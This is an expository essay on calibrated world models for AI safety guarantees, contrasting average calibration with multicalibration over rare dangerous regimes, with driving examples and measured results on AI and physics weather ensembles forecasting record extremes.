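# Calibration on average and calibration where harm occurs: multicalibration over safety-relevant regimes

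## What is a calibrated world model, and what does a safety guarantee take from it?

A world model is a description of an environment that gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and an action. Engineers write some of these models by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers and epidemic simulations. Machine learning produces others from video, sensor logs or trial and error. A machine, or the people responsible for it, can use the model to predict an action's probable results before anyone takes it.

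A world model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten of the events to which it gives a 10% chance should happen. Several proposals for keeping advanced AI safe depend on calibration because they let a system act only when the chance of harm, calculated with a world model, is below some limit. But the probabilities can match the frequencies overall and still be badly wrong in the few situations where most of the harm happens. Multicalibration is a stronger standard that requires the match to hold separately within each of many chosen kinds of situation.

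### One probability for each state

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form for world models. The model builds an internal state from the history of observations and actions. For each candidate action, it then gives a joint probability distribution over the next internal state, the next observation, the reward, a safety cost, and a variable for events such as the breach of a constraint. A planner can chain these steps to compare sequences of actions. Designs differ a lot in how much they predict. Some generate video of possible futures, while MuZero, which plans by tree search, predicts only the quantities that help it choose a move.

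Most of this detail is unnecessary for questions of safety. Consider one harm that people can recognise afterwards, such as a car skidding out of its lane within the next ten seconds. Let $x$ be the state, including the action the system is about to take, and let $Y$ be 1 if the harm follows and 0 if it does not. The world model then reduces to one function, $p(x)$, the stated probability that the harm follows from $x$.

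There is also a true probability, $p^*(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$, but we can't compare $p(x)$ with it directly because we never observe it. As Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, we only see outcomes, such as whether the car skidded. Any check on $p$ therefore has to pool many cases and count how often the outcome occurred. Nearly all of the theory of calibration is about which cases to pool.

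The true probability $p^*(x)$ depends on what the state $x$ records. If $x$ leaves out the ice on the road, $p^*(x)$ averages over icy and dry roads that look the same to the sensors. For this reason, Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, call a forecast ideal only relative to the information available. This matters for learned world models. Wang and colleagues note that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in a variable needed to choose the safe action. A model that learned its internal state from reward alone may merge these histories, and if it does, adjusting its probabilities cannot separate them again.

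### Calibration on average

The usual standard pools all the cases to which the model gives the same probability. Such a pool is a level set. *Marginal calibration*, or calibration on average, means that in every level set the harm happens as often as stated:

$$E[Y \mid p(X) = v] = v \quad \text{for every value } v \text{ that the model uses.}$$

Suppose a driving model assigns a skid probability of 1% to 8,000 of 10,000 approaches to junctions and 5% to the other 2,000. If 80 of the 8,000 and 100 of the 2,000 end in a skid, the model is marginally calibrated.

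Calibration is useful for making decisions. Gopalan and Hu consider someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by leaving it at home on a wet one. A person who knows the true probability of rain should carry the umbrella whenever that probability is at least 0.1. A person who has only a calibrated forecast should apply the same rule to the forecast, and their expected loss is the one the forecast implies. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, gives the general result that acting on a calibrated forecast as if it were the truth is optimal among all policies based only on the forecast. He warns that this optimality holds on average over observations and can fail for any particular one.

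In the example, 180 of the 10,000 approaches end in a skid, a base rate of 1.8%. A model that forecasts 1.8% for every approach has a single level set, and the frequency in it is 1.8%, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But it contains no information about any particular junction. Simeone uses this constant forecast to show that calibration is different from accuracy, as do Gopalan and Hu. If a car may proceed whenever the stated risk is below 2%, this forecast would allow it to proceed on every approach, including the 2,000 where the risk is 5%.

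The term "marginal calibration" has more than one meaning. In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) and much of the machine-learning literature, it has the meaning just given. In the forecasting literature it often refers to a weaker property, which *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) states as the requirement that the average probability assigned to exceeding a threshold equal the true unconditional probability of exceeding it. For a yes-or-no harm, that amounts to $E[p(X)] = E[Y]$. A model that gave 2.25% to the 8,000 safer approaches and zero to the 2,000 dangerous ones would pass, since its forecasts average 1.8%, the true overall rate. Forecasters call the stronger condition auto-calibration, and Resin and colleagues, who complain of a "perplexing variety of names", show that for binary outcomes several other notions are equivalent to it. Below, marginal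 calibration always means the stronger condition, $E[Y \mid p(X) = v] = v$.

The difference between the two properties matters in practice for world models that work by simulation. Resin and colleagues consider a forecaster who draws a few samples from exactly the right distribution and reports the sample frequencies. This forecast has the weaker property but not the stronger one. For example, a world model with perfect dynamics might estimate the risk of a skid by simulating ten futures in a state where the true risk is 2%. About 82% of the time, none of the ten futures contains a skid and the stated risk is zero, yet a skid follows in 2% of those cases. When one future does contain a skid, the stated risk is 10%, though the true risk is still 2%. So even a world model with perfect dynamics can produce miscalibrated probabilities if it simulates too few futures.

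### Regimes, and the scale between two standards

A *regime* is a set of states that an observer can recognise before the outcome is known, such as "wet road at night". Other terms in the literature are *group* and *subpopulation*. The *mass* of a regime is its share of all cases under the data distribution. The *gap* is the observed frequency minus the stated probability within a regime or level set.

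Suppose 200 of the 10,000 approaches happen on a wet road at night, the model gives each of them a 1% risk of a skid, and 40 end in one. The regime has a mass of 2% and a gap of $0.20 - 0.01 = 0.19$. The model can still be marginally calibrated, because those 40 skids may be half of the 80 in the 1% level set. Gopalan and Hu give a medical example in which a predictor of disease risk is calibrated over the general population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect overall calibration much. They add that nobody would trust the predictor for those patients.

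*Full conditional calibration* is the opposite extreme from marginal calibration, and requires $p(x) = p^*(x)$ at every state. Gopalan and Hu's survey relates the two by imagining a second world, in which a random draw decides each harm with exactly the probability $p(x)$ that the model states. If the model is marginally calibrated, an observer who sees only the stated probability and the outcome cannot tell this imaginary world from the real one. An observer who also sees whether the road was wet and the hour late can tell them apart, because about two of the 200 wet-night approaches end in a skid in the imaginary world and 40 do in the real one. An observer who sees the whole state, and enough cases, can tell the two worlds apart unless $p = p^*$.

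Calibration requirements become stricter as the observer is allowed to sort the cases more finely. Full conditional calibration is what one would want for safety, but no method can guarantee it from finite data without strong assumptions. Marginal calibration is easy to achieve but may be of little use, as the constant forecast shows. Calibration within regimes lies between the two, and multicalibration requires it in every regime of a chosen family at once.

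### What a guarantee takes from the model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the most explicit proposal to rest safety on a world model. It argues that testing can find dangerous behaviour but cannot rule it out, so developers of high-stakes systems should have to supply a quantitative guarantee instead. In its framework, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. An algorithm called the verifier then produces a proof, or at least a sound bound on the probability of failure. For a self-driving car, the specification would be a rulebook of lawful and careful driving, and the world model would cover other road users, the layout of the road, the time of day and the weather.

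In the formal definition, a specification $\psi$ assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy $\pi$ and a world model $m$, such as the probability of avoiding collisions. The verifier computes or estimates $\psi(\pi, m)$, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. This result describes how the policy behaves in the model $m$, not on real roads.

What has to be true for the result to hold on the road as well? In the simplest case the proof bounds the average risk over the states in which the policy acts. Write $E_\pi$ for that average. The proved figure is $E_\pi[p(X)]$, the real one is $E_\pi[p^*(X)]$, and the guarantee is off by

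$$E_\pi[\,p^*(X) - p(X)\,].$$

Marginal calibration makes this difference zero if the policy encounters states in the same proportions as the data used to check the model, but does not constrain it otherwise. In the example, a delivery service that drives only on wet nights would have a proof of 1% risk and a real risk of 20%. The proof applies to reality only to the extent that the model's probabilities are correct in the states the bound depends on, and the policy strongly influences which states those are.

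Dalrymple and colleagues account for the possibility that the model is wrong. If a proof covers $n$ steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, they calculate that the specification holds in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a thousand, that leaves about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. But the calculation takes $\varepsilon$ as given, and an $\varepsilon$ estimated over all driving may not hold on wet nights. They would also let the model return a set of probability distributions where a single distribution would claim too much, so that the verifier has to cover every member. This protects the guarantee if the set contains the true distribution, but it weakens the bound. Whether the set contains the true distribution in particular states is again an empirical question about those states.

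They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right. It also means people can test the assumptions, and calibration is one of the tests.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) studies safety filters, which override a robot's chosen action when a score learned inside a world model predicts unavoidable failure. For a simulated car, the world model was trained on 1,500 trajectories on normal ground. Cao and Bansal then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Under the existing filters they compared, the car steered too late and hit the obstacle. One of those filters uses disagreement among an ensemble of predictors as its warning sign, but disagreement stayed low across the state space because the predictors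 were all wrong in similar ways. This is a toy setting, and it is a harsher test than a rare regime would be, because the training data contained no examples of the slippery zone. Still, the result counts against relying on a model's own uncertainty estimates, because the error became visible only when Cao and Bansal compared the predictions with the car's later observations.

Internal checks can similarly miss errors when language models write the world model as code, an approach Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, turn descriptions of nine simple games into formal models, three times each. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a strict mechanical audit, with probabilities that sum to one and no broken transitions, but only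 28 of them exactly matched the structure of the human-written reference. Some mismatches are probably harmless, since the comparison can penalise a formal model for splitting one state into two. But a verifier could have worked with nearly all of these models, and a valid proof about the wrong game says very little about the intended one.

In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple describes moving his own ARIA programme, Safeguarded AI, from assurance for physical control systems to a broader toolkit for mathematical assurance. The second version of the programme's thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), sets out a plan to build AI-enabled tools for formal modelling and verification, with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann proposes checking models against reality through run-time monitoring,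 which tests whether incoming observations are consistent with the model, and through better ways for people to audit the model's assumptions. The thesis does not require the model's probabilities to be calibrated, on average or in any regime.

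## How can a model be right on average and wrong where harm occurs?

Marginal calibration requires the overall harm rate in each level set to match the predicted rate, but it does not constrain how the harms are distributed within the set. The skids on wet nights could therefore stay hidden in the 1% level set.

### One dangerous regime

Suppose a driving model assigns a 0.2% probability of collision to each of a million recorded approaches to pedestrian crossings. (The figures are invented and far above real accident rates, to keep the arithmetic simple.) In 10,000 of these approaches, which we call regime R, a parked van hides part of the pavement. R has a mass of 1% among these million cases and a true harm rate of 5%, so it accounts for 500 collisions. The other 990,000 approaches have a true rate of about 0.15% and account for 1,500. In total, 2,000 of the million approaches end in a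 collision, which is exactly 0.2%, so the model is perfectly calibrated at that value.

Yet the actual risk in R is 25 times what the model predicts. The model underestimates the risk there by 4.8 percentage points and overestimates it by about 0.05 points on all the other approaches. The two errors cancel on average because the other approaches are 99 times as numerous. *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (Xiong, Deng and colleagues, 2023) calls this the cancellation effect. In the paper's example, a classifier assigns 70% confidence to every input but is right 50% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. Its calibration error is zero, although its confidence is off by 20 points in each half.

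The usual recalibration methods cannot fix this. They replace each stated probability with a new one based only on its value, so R and the other approaches would all receive the same new probability. In the driving example, the best such probability is 0.2%, which the model already gives.

### How large the error can be

The 5% in the example is far from the worst case. Let $\mu$ be the mass of a regime, $r$ its true harm rate, and $v$ the probability that the model gives throughout the regime. The harms inside the regime make up a share $\mu r$ of all cases. They cannot outnumber the harms in the whole level set, which make up a share of at most $v$. So $\mu r \le v$, and

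$$r \le \frac{v}{\mu}.$$

For R the limit is 0.2% divided by 1%, or 20%. A perfectly calibrated model could still reach this limit if all 2,000 collisions happened in R. If the regime's mass is no larger than $v$, the limit is 100%. For example, if a regime holds one in every 500 approaches, all the approaches in it could end in collisions.

Real models are never perfectly calibrated. The common summary is the expected calibration error, $e$, which is the distance between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each level set, averaged over all cases. In the worst case the whole of this error belongs to the level set that contains the regime, and all of the extra harm falls inside the regime. The limit then becomes

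$$r \le \frac{v + e}{\mu}.$$

An error of 0.1 percentage points sounds negligible, but for a regime with a mass of 1% it adds ten points to the limit.

| Mass of the regime | Highest possible harm rate if $v$ = 0.2% and $e$ = 0 | The same if $e$ = 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 1% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 2% | 3% |
| 1% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.2% | 100% | 100% |

Marginal calibration therefore does constrain large regimes. If the model predicts 0.2% and is perfectly calibrated, the harm rate cannot exceed 1% in any regime that holds at least a fifth of the cases. The same guarantee for a regime that holds 1% of the cases would require $v + e$ to be no more than 0.01%. Researchers often report calibration errors of several percentage points for learned models, and with an error that large, marginal calibration puts no limit on the harm rate in a regime this small.

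### What happens to a certificate

Suppose a verifier uses the model to certify a controller and finds that its risk of a collision is 0.2% per approach. If the controller meets hidden pavements as often as the recorded drivers did, the certificate is correct. But suppose it operates in a district full of delivery vans and spends 20% of its approaches in R. Its true harm rate is then

$$0.2 \times 5\% + 0.8 \times 0.15\% \approx 1.1\%,$$

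which is over five times the certified figure. Over 100 independent approaches, the certificate implies an 18% chance of at least one collision, and the real chance is 68%. Nothing in the calibration data contradicts the certificate, because the model's probabilities match the frequencies in those data exactly. And 1.1% is still mild compared with what marginal calibration permits. With a harm rate of 20% in R, the same controller would have a collision on 4% of its approaches.

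R is a problem for a guarantee that limits the risk of each action separately, even if R's share never changes. As with the constant forecast of 1.8%, any limit above the stated 0.2% would permit every approach in R.

Safety filters can fail in a similar way. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses held-out unsafe actions to set a filter's threshold so that it accepts a new unsafe action with probability at most a chosen $\delta$. This bound is an average over all unsafe actions. In the driving example, a quarter of the collisions happen in R, so a filter with $\delta$ at 5% could accept one in five of the actions that lead to those collisions, reject every other unsafe action, and still meet its bound.

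### Why the errors gather in dangerous states

This shows only that large errors in a dangerous regime are possible. If a model's errors were random, it would overstate the risk in such regimes about as often as it understated it. But there are several reasons to expect understatement, some supported by experiments and others only by argument.

One reason is a shortage of examples. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) traces the difficulty of making self-driving cars safe to the rarity of safety-critical events combined with the enormous variety of driving situations. In the example, 1,000 recorded approaches would include about ten from R. Even if the true harm rate in R is 5%, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten ends in a collision, in which case the data would contain no sign that R is dangerous.

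The records are also selective. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that when a risky encounter appears in a driving log, it almost always ends safely, because the driver or safety operator usually resolves it in time. A model trained on such logs learns what follows danger mainly from cases that ended well. Two models, Vista and GEM, often generated collision-free video when the researchers started them on dashcam footage from the last two seconds before real crashes. Held-out logs from the same source have the same gap, so checking a model against them would probably not reveal the problem.

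Models also tend to be overconfident on unusual inputs. Xiong and colleagues tested 504 image classifiers, comparing images that received similar confidence but lay in either sparse or dense regions of the classifier's internal representation, as measured by their distance from neighbouring images. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant for over 80% of the classifiers, and most were less accurate in the sparse regions. Temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method, did not noticeably help. Overfitting may partly explain the lower accuracy in sparse regions. In one comparison, the difference in accuracy between training and validation images was 31.67 points in sparse regions and 0.6 points in dense ones.

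*Beyond Confidence* (Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for logistic regression on normally distributed data. The fitted model is overconfident, more so for less typical inputs, and the gap widens as the sample shrinks. The theorem assumes that the inputs have only a weak effect on the outcome, which keeps the true probabilities near one half, so it does not directly cover events as rare as collisions. The image experiments do not measure danger either, since a rare image is usually harmless. Rarity is linked to danger because people avoid dangerous situations, which makes those situations rare in the data.

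More data would help less if using it barely lowers the training loss. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) splits the expected error of a forecast into three parts: a calibration loss, an irreducible loss due to chance, and a *grouping loss*, which arises when cases with the same stated probability have different true probabilities. The split applies to the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. In the driving example, the Brier score is about 0.0020. If the risk is uniform within R and uniform outside it, the grouping loss is only 1.2% of that score, so giving exactly the right probability on every approach would improve the score by only 1.2%. With the logarithmic loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, the improvement would be about 8%, which is still small for correcting a 25-fold error in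 the regime that produces a quarter of the collisions.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which introduced multicalibration, describes the same incentive in lending. An algorithm that maximises a bank's returns may focus on distinguishing between applicants outside a disadvantaged group, where there is more to gain, and give everyone inside the group the same low probability of repaying. The example is hypothetical, but the reasoning applies to any small regime.

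For models that generate video, the imbalance is worse, because most of each image is background. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* reports that a model trained with a loss that weighted every part of the image equally produced good ordinary footage but predicted the behaviour of nearby road users poorly. The researchers therefore added weight to the regions those road users occupy, and drew about half of the training samples from a collection of accident videos. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, make the general argument without an experiment. When a car turns left across traffic, the most likely future is a clear crossing, but the possibility that a pedestrian will step out from behind an obstacle should determine whether the car accelerates. Training for likelihood or visual realism may suppress the evidence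 for that pedestrian.

Giving rare events more weight distorts the predicted probabilities. In *SAFER*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a collision predictor for a driving planner with a loss that counts each collision 20 times. The output that minimises this loss is 3.9% when the true risk is 0.2%, and 51% when the true risk is 5%. This does little harm in their system, which uses the output as a penalty when it compares manoeuvres. But a safety guarantee needs the actual probability, and Ma and colleagues note that anyone who oversamples rare events has to recalibrate afterwards.

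Weighting also cannot help if the model has lost the information that distinguishes R. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) describes a calibrated predictor as one that sorts inputs into groups and gives each input the average true probability of its group. The definition allows any grouping, however crude. In a world model, the grouping depends partly on the encoder, the component that compresses observations into an internal state. Mootz and colleagues explain that encoders trained to make the next internal state predictable can do well at this while discarding features that matter for safety. As with merged histories, a filter that relies on the internal state then cannot tell some safe situations from unsafe ones. A second encoder, trained on safety labels, can recover what the first one discarded, but not what the sensors failed to record. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially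 Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), for example, a world model with only a camera gave many pouring motions that ended in a spill a lower probability of failure than a model with additional sensing did.

The planner can make matters worse by searching for actions that look good. Suppose ten manoeuvres each carry a true risk of 2%, and the model independently rates each one at either 1% or 3%, with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average. But a planner that picks the lowest estimate will almost always choose a manoeuvre rated at 1%, which is half the true risk.

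Qu and colleagues prove a general version of this effect, known as the optimizer's curse. Let $J(a)$ be the value the model predicts for action $a$, $J^*(a)$ its true value, and $e_J(a) = J(a) - J^*(a)$ the error. The planner chooses $\hat a$, the action with the highest predicted value, while the best action is $a^*$. Since $J(\hat a) \ge J(a^*)$,

$$J^*(a^*) - J^*(\hat a) \;\le\; e_J(\hat a) - e_J(a^*).$$

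If the errors average zero for every fixed action, the last term does too. On average, the planner then overestimates the value of its chosen action by at least as much as it loses by not choosing the best one.

Calibration on logged driving may not prevent this. The theorem assumes estimates that are unbiased for each action, which is a different property from calibration. In the example with ten manoeuvres, those rated at 1% have a true risk of 2%, so the model is not calibrated. A model calibrated on logged driving would not make that error on average over the actions in the log. But a planner chooses different actions from the drivers in the log, and Wang and colleagues note in their survey that average calibration does not prove that the plans selected for execution are calibrated. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) gives a bound on the planner's loss that depends on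 both the model's error on its training data and how the planner's choices differ from the behaviour recorded there.

In the driving example, the planner can end up in R even without an unusually low estimate. Hidden pavements may be rare in the log partly because careful drivers choose another street when they see a row of vans. The model gives the planner 0.2% for both streets, so the planner does not avoid the vans and takes that street whenever it is quicker. R's share could plausibly rise from 1% to 20% this way, though this is an argument rather than a measured result.

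Models can also overstate risk. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) cites several studies of motion planners in which collisions were much rarer than the stated bound, so the robots were too cautious. But a model can overstate risk in most states and understate it in a few, so these results are weak reassurance about rare regimes. *CoSel* (2026) reports both errors in one driving predictor. It overstated moderate risks, but when it used only the car's own detections, 7.1% of the trajectories it rated at zero risk hit another road user. The MPPI paper also describes *probability dilution*, in which greater uncertainty lowers the stated risk. A planner with a very uncertain estimate of another car's position may spread the probability over so wide an area that the part in its own path falls below the limit.

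### When the average is enough

Marginal calibration is enough for someone who cares only about total harm, as long as the regime's share never changes. An insurer that covers a million approaches with the same mix of streets and driving should expect 2,000 collisions. The insurer can predict that total without knowing that 500 of them happen in R.

Strictly, only the mix of states within each level set has to stay fixed. A controller can spend more time in states with a stated risk of 5% and less in states with 0.2% without invalidating its certificate, as long as the harm rate at each stated value remains the same. The problem in the driving example arose because R's share of one level set rose while the stated probability stayed at 0.2%.

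Calibration on average can also be enough when finer distinctions would not change any decision. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a calibrated classifier whose probabilities are wrong for every input but whose decisions are as accurate as possible, because each stated probability is on the same side of the decision threshold as the true one. If the driving rule permitted any action with a risk below 10%, the approaches in R would be allowed even if the car used the correct figure of 5%. If the limit were 1%, the car would stop if it used the correct figure.

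## What do measurements in rare and extreme conditions show?

The driving examples above used invented figures, but weather forecasting provides measured ones. A weather model is a world model without actions, and forecasters can check it against new observations every day. They also have a clear definition of an extreme, such as a temperature higher than any in several decades of data for that place and month.

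A forecast centre gets probabilities from a weather model by running it many times from slightly different starting conditions. The set of runs is called an *ensemble*. If 5 of 50 runs exceed a threshold, the forecast probability of exceeding it is 10%.

### Record heat in 2022

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared forecasts of temperature over all the world's land in 2022. Their baseline was the IFS ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which makes 50 runs of a physics-based model. They also tested a version corrected with EMOS (ensemble model output statistics), a standard method that replaces the 50 runs with a normal distribution. The distribution's mean and variance depend on the runs in a way fitted to past forecasts at each location. They compared both versions with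 two AI models that learned from past weather, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ensembles of 56 and 64 runs.

For each grid cell, month and hour of the day, the researchers set thresholds ranging from the 90th percentile to the maximum of the 1979–2017 temperatures. They divided the number of times the temperature exceeded each threshold in 2022 by the number expected from the forecast probabilities. This *occurrence ratio* is 1 if the two numbers agree, and above 1 if the forecasts gave the event too little probability.

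Three days ahead, the raw IFS ensemble's ratio of observed to predicted events was 1.14 at the 90th percentile and 1.48 for record heat, meaning that 148 records happened for every 100 it predicted. EMOS predicted too many events, and its ratio fell from 0.89 at the 90th percentile to 0.72 for records. The AI ensembles' ratios stayed close to 1 at every threshold, at 0.94 to 0.96 for WeatherGen and about 0.97 on records for WeatherNext 2.

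The EMOS result is the most instructive because the usual checks would not have revealed its error on record temperatures. Over all temperatures, outcomes fell within its distributions about as often as they should, and its spread matched its errors better than the AI ensembles' spread did. But the EMOS-corrected ensemble predicted 39% too many records, while the raw ensemble predicted 32% too few. Wessel and colleagues suggest that the tail of a normal distribution is too heavy for record temperatures.

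The ratio of 1.48 is an average over day and night conditions. The IFS ensemble was much better calibrated by day, and the three-day forecasts in this comparison apply to midnight UTC, when it is night over 63.5% of the world's land. A single global ratio does not show that the error is concentrated at night.

WeatherNext 2 also had a Brier score for record heat 24% better than the raw ensemble's, compared with improvements of 21% for WeatherGen and 14% for EMOS. For example, London broke its July temperature record on 19 July 2022, during a heatwave. Even 12 hours earlier, all 50 runs of the IFS ensemble were below the observed temperature, while WeatherGen still gave substantial probability to temperatures near it.

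### Further beyond the record

One year of one variable is a narrow test, and temperature is unusually smooth in space and time. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) adds cold and wind, again over land in 2022, and compares four AI ensembles with the IFS ensemble. It takes records from 1979 to 2021 and moves the threshold past the record in steps. Each step is a multiple of the local standard deviation, which measures how much that month's extreme value varies from year to year.

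Their main score compares the whole upper part of a forecast with the outcome. Let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$, let $y$ be the outcome, and let $t$ be the threshold. The score is

$$\int_t^\infty \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. A forecast loses points if it gives too little probability to an extreme that happens, and also if it gives probability to one that doesn't.

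In forecasts two days ahead, all four AI ensembles beat the IFS ensemble at the record threshold, by 18% to 34% for heat and 34% to 41% for cold. For wind, three were 16% to 19% better, but GenCast-mini, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast model, was 29% worse. The advantage for heat grew to between 55% and 62% at two standard deviations past the record. The advantages generally shrank at longer lead times, and some of those for wind disappeared.

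Despite these good scores, the total probabilities were badly wrong. At two standard deviations past the heat record, the IFS ensemble predicted 8.3 times as many exceedances as occurred. Two of the AI ensembles, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, predicted 2.2 and 2.5 times as many. The others, ArchesWeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, predicted about two thirds as many as occurred. An ensemble that overstates the risk by a factor of 2.5 can still look excellent when compared with the IFS ensemble.

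At the heat record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record occurred, because it gave less probability to false alarms. Its loss on the records that did occur barely changed. For cold two standard deviations past the record, however, all four AI ensembles improved on the extremes that occurred.

Only 28 combinations of grid cell and time passed the most extreme heat threshold, and neighbouring cells may belong to the same heatwave. The factor of 8.3 is therefore based on very few independent events.

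### Two versions of the truth

Wessel and colleagues found that the IFS ensemble predicts too few heat records, but Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicts far too many of the deepest ones. The findings may differ partly because the two studies used different measurements of what happened.

No instrument measures the temperature in every grid cell, so researchers compare forecasts with a reconstruction that combines observations with a model. The ERA5 reconstruction uses a single model version for its whole history, while HRES-fc0 comes from the newer, higher-resolution model that the European Centre ran operationally in 2022. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 cases appear in both.

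Their main results use HRES-fc0, the data on which the two AI models were last trained. When scored against ERA5 instead, the AI models lost much of their advantage, and the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. In 2020, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat the IFS ensemble when scored against ERA5 but came last against HRES-fc0.

Changing the reference dataset leaves the forecast probabilities the same, so the occurrence ratio rises and falls in proportion to the number of observed records. With ERA5's smaller count, the raw IFS ensemble's ratio would fall from 1.48 to about 1.16, and WeatherNext 2's from 0.97 to about 0.76. This calculation is rough because the published ratios weight cells by area and these figures apply to one hour of the day. The near-perfect calibration of the AI ensembles is thus partly a result of checking them against the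 dataset they learned to reproduce.

Van Velthoven and colleagues used ERA5 for their main results and all their thresholds. On their coarser grid, ERA5 has more heat records over land than HRES-fc0 (5,129 against 3,514), the opposite of what Wessel and colleagues found. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that the IFS ensemble may have scored worse because its climate differs from the one used to set the thresholds, and that this could explain part of the AI models' growing advantage for heat.

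Weather stations offer a more independent check, although both datasets draw on their measurements. Wessel and colleagues found that, at 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the IFS ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better. These results support the ranking, though the margins are smaller than in the gridded data. They don't show that the AI models' probabilities for records are correct at the stations.

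### Why an ideal forecast can look too low

Earlier in 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, a single high-resolution run of the European Centre's physics model. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated the margin by which new records exceeded old ones. Their errors grew with that margin. Zhang and colleagues interpreted this as evidence of a structural limit on how far AI models can extrapolate.

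Those AI models are deterministic, meaning they give one value for each place and time. They are trained to minimise squared error or something close to it, so the value approximates the average of the possible futures. Suppose the possible temperatures on a certain day follow a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 1.5°C, and the local record is 40°C. A model that forecasts the average would give 38°C and predict no record, although the chance of one is 9%. A single run of an ideal physics model would show a record on 9% of such days, though often on the wrong ones.

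Now consider only the days on which the record did fall. The average temperature on those days is 40.7°C, so the forecast of 38°C looks 2.7 degrees too low. On days above 41°C it looks 3.6 degrees too low. Nothing is wrong with the forecast, whose error is zero on average over all the days. Van Velthoven and colleagues give the general argument. Let $\mu = E[Z \mid I]$ be the ideal forecast of an outcome $Z$ from the available information $I$. Then for any threshold $u$ that the outcome may or may not exceed,

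$$\mu - E[Z \mid I, Z > u] < 0,$$

and the difference can only grow or stay the same as $u$ rises. Errors that grow with the margin are therefore what one should expect even from a model with no difficulty extrapolating.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named this problem and showed that it also affects probabilities. Suppose a model states the exact risk for each of the million approaches to pedestrian crossings in the previous section: 5% where a van hides the pavement and about 0.15% elsewhere. Among the 2,000 approaches that ended in a collision, the average stated risk is 1.4%, so someone who looked only at those cases would conclude that the model had failed. A model that gave 50% to every approach would look far better on the same cases, although it would predict 500,000 collisions in total.

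In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, each outcome is the sum of a signal that the forecaster can see and unpredictable noise. An ideal forecaster reports the signal, and an "extremist" reports the signal plus 2.5. Over all 10,000 outcomes, the average error is 0.64 for the ideal forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist has the lower average error, 1.16 compared with 1.35.

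Forecasters face a dilemma because the public mostly judges them after disasters, which makes it tempting to predict disaster all the time. Lerch and colleagues cite the Italian scientists whom a court convicted of manslaughter in 2012 for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake, and whom a higher court later acquitted. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same problem in ordinary business, where a shop questions its sales forecast when the strawberries run out by midday.

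The remedy is to sort cases only by what someone could have known beforehand. Evaluators can fix a threshold in advance and score every case, including those that stay below it. They can also group cases by the forecast, or by regime if the regime is recognisable before the outcome is known. For example, they can fairly check a model's probabilities on "wet road at night" but not on "approaches that ended in a skid".

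Even careful studies report some figures calculated only on cases selected by their outcome. Wessel and colleagues found that 39% to 45% of observed heat records were above every run of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 9% to 16% for EMOS. On this measure EMOS looks at least as good as the AI models, but it predicted far too many records.

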